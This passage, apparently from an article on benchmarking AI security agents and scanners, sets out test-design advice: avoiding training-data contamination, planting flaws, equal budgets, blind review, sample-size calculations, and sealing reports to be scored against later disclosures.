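The tester should also keep the model and reasoning effort constant, and record each run's actual cost, because requests already in progress can push it over the limit. Nobody outside OpenAI can freeze the model on its servers, but running all the tools in the same week reduces the risk that one changes partway through the test.

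**A test should use flaws that the models can't have seen.** According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's training data end in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5's run through June. A test of both therefore needs flaws that became public in July or later. The tester should also remove the project's later history and block web access.

**A third party can plant more flaws** if there are too few new public ones. Whoever plants them shouldn't work for any of the tool makers or use a model from the same family as one under test. The tester should publish separate scores for planted and natural flaws. The test should also include some repaired code, so that agents lose marks for reporting flaws that are no longer there.

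**A fair test gives rival tools the same budget.** Defending Code raised Opus 5.5's recall by nearly eight points but cost about ten times as much per change. Ten ordinary runs might have done as well. A buyer could run GPT-5.6 Sol five times in the general tool for the price of one scan with Codex Security. A fair test would also include a conventional scanner and a plain model run repeatedly. Every tool would scan the same version of the code, because if maintainers fix flaws between tests, the later tools have fewer left to find.

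The tester should run each agent several times and publish both the average for a single run and the combined total. In a test reported in *Antaeus* (2026), general coding agents found a confirmed flaw again in fewer than 60% of repeated runs on average.

**Reviewers should not know which tool produced each report.** Reports from different tools have recognisable styles, so someone should first rewrite them all in the same format. Two reviewers can then judge each report independently and settle their disagreements before they learn which tool produced it. They should make separate judgements on whether the problem is real, whether it affects security and how severe it is.

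**The tester should publish every report**, including wrong ones, duplicates and those from failed runs. A run with no findings should come with a list of the files the agent examined, since it may have skipped the file with the flaw. Codex Security writes such a record to `coverage.json`. If an agent finds a new vulnerability, the tester can publish a hash of the report first and release the text once the maintainers have fixed the problem.

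### How many flaws a test needs

The number of flaws depends on how precise the result has to be. If *p* is the expected recall and *d* is the acceptable error, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives:

```
n  =  1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²
   =  1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.03²
   =  314
```

So to check a recall of 92% to within three percentage points, a tester needs about 314 flaws. For five points, about 113 are enough. A test needs more flaws if recall is lower:

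| Expected recall | Flaws needed for ±5 points | Flaws needed for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 113 | 314 |
| 80% | 246 | 683 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 |

Codex Security's recall in Yang and colleagues' test was close to 50%, so planning for the top row would be risky. At that test's average cost per scan, one run on 384 flaws would cost about $1,400, and five runs about $7,200.

These numbers assume that each flaw is an independent trial. With five flaws in each repository and the modest correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the tester would need 40% more flaws, or about 440 instead of 314, spread over 88 repositories. Adding repositories is therefore better than adding flaws from the same few.

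A tester may need many more flaws to find out which of two good tools is better. Snyk Code and Claude Code disagreed on 28 of Tal and colleagues' 108 flaws. Snyk Code found 16 of these and Claude Code found 12, a split that could easily be chance. If the true split is the same, a test would need about 380 disagreements, and therefore nearly 1,500 flaws, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For most buyers, a difference that small wouldn't be worth testing for.

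### Recording findings now and scoring them later

A tester can scan today's code, seal the reports, and wait for other people to find flaws in that code. Unlike with a collection of old flaws, the model can't have trained on flaws that hadn't been found yet, and the tester doesn't have to plant any.

*PROBE* imitates this with past data. Paina and colleagues took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then ran agents on the old code, and the best one found 20.8% of the bugs. But GPT-5.6 Sol's training data cover about three-quarters of those 18 months, so the model may have seen many of the fixes. A test that starts now would avoid this problem.

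The scoring would work like this:

1. Save a copy of each project and scan it with every tool.
2. Publish a hash of each tool's complete set of reports on the same day, including empty ones.
3. Collect the vulnerabilities that other people disclose over the next year or two.
4. Remove those that entered the code after the scan.
5. Reveal the reports and count how many of the remaining flaws each tool had found.

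Collecting enough flaws could take a long time. Yang and colleagues' nine projects yielded 265 usable flaws in 18 months, or about 15 a month. In *PROBE*, only about half of the bugs that maintainers fixed could be traced to the original code. At those rates, nine projects would provide 113 flaws in about 15 months and 314 in about three and a half years. With 27 similar projects, the tester could have 314 in a little over a year.

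This design measures recall but not precision, because a report that matches no later disclosure may still be right. In *PROBE*, no agent's precision was above 8.1% when only matches counted as correct, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports it could decide on. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect agent's precision would be only 26% to 47% if measured by matches, since maintainers take years to fix some bugs. To measure precision, reviewers would still have to check a random sample of the reports.

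Keeping the reports sealed for a year also raises an ethical problem, because it leaves users exposed to flaws that the agent has already found. But sending the reports to the maintainers changes the result. Suppose other people would have found 100 flaws over the next year, and the agent has already found 60 of them. If the reports lead maintainers to fix 30 of those 60, other people will find only the remaining 70. The agent found 30 of these, so its recall appears to be 43% instead of 60%.

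Maintainers could help test an agent against vulnerabilities they know about but haven't yet fixed or made public. A large project has some of these at any time. If the tester scans the current code and immediately sends the maintainers all the findings, they can count how many of the known flaws the agent found. The tester doesn't need to see the secret list, and the test doesn't delay any fixes. A single project may have only a handful of such flaws, so dozens of projects would have to take part.
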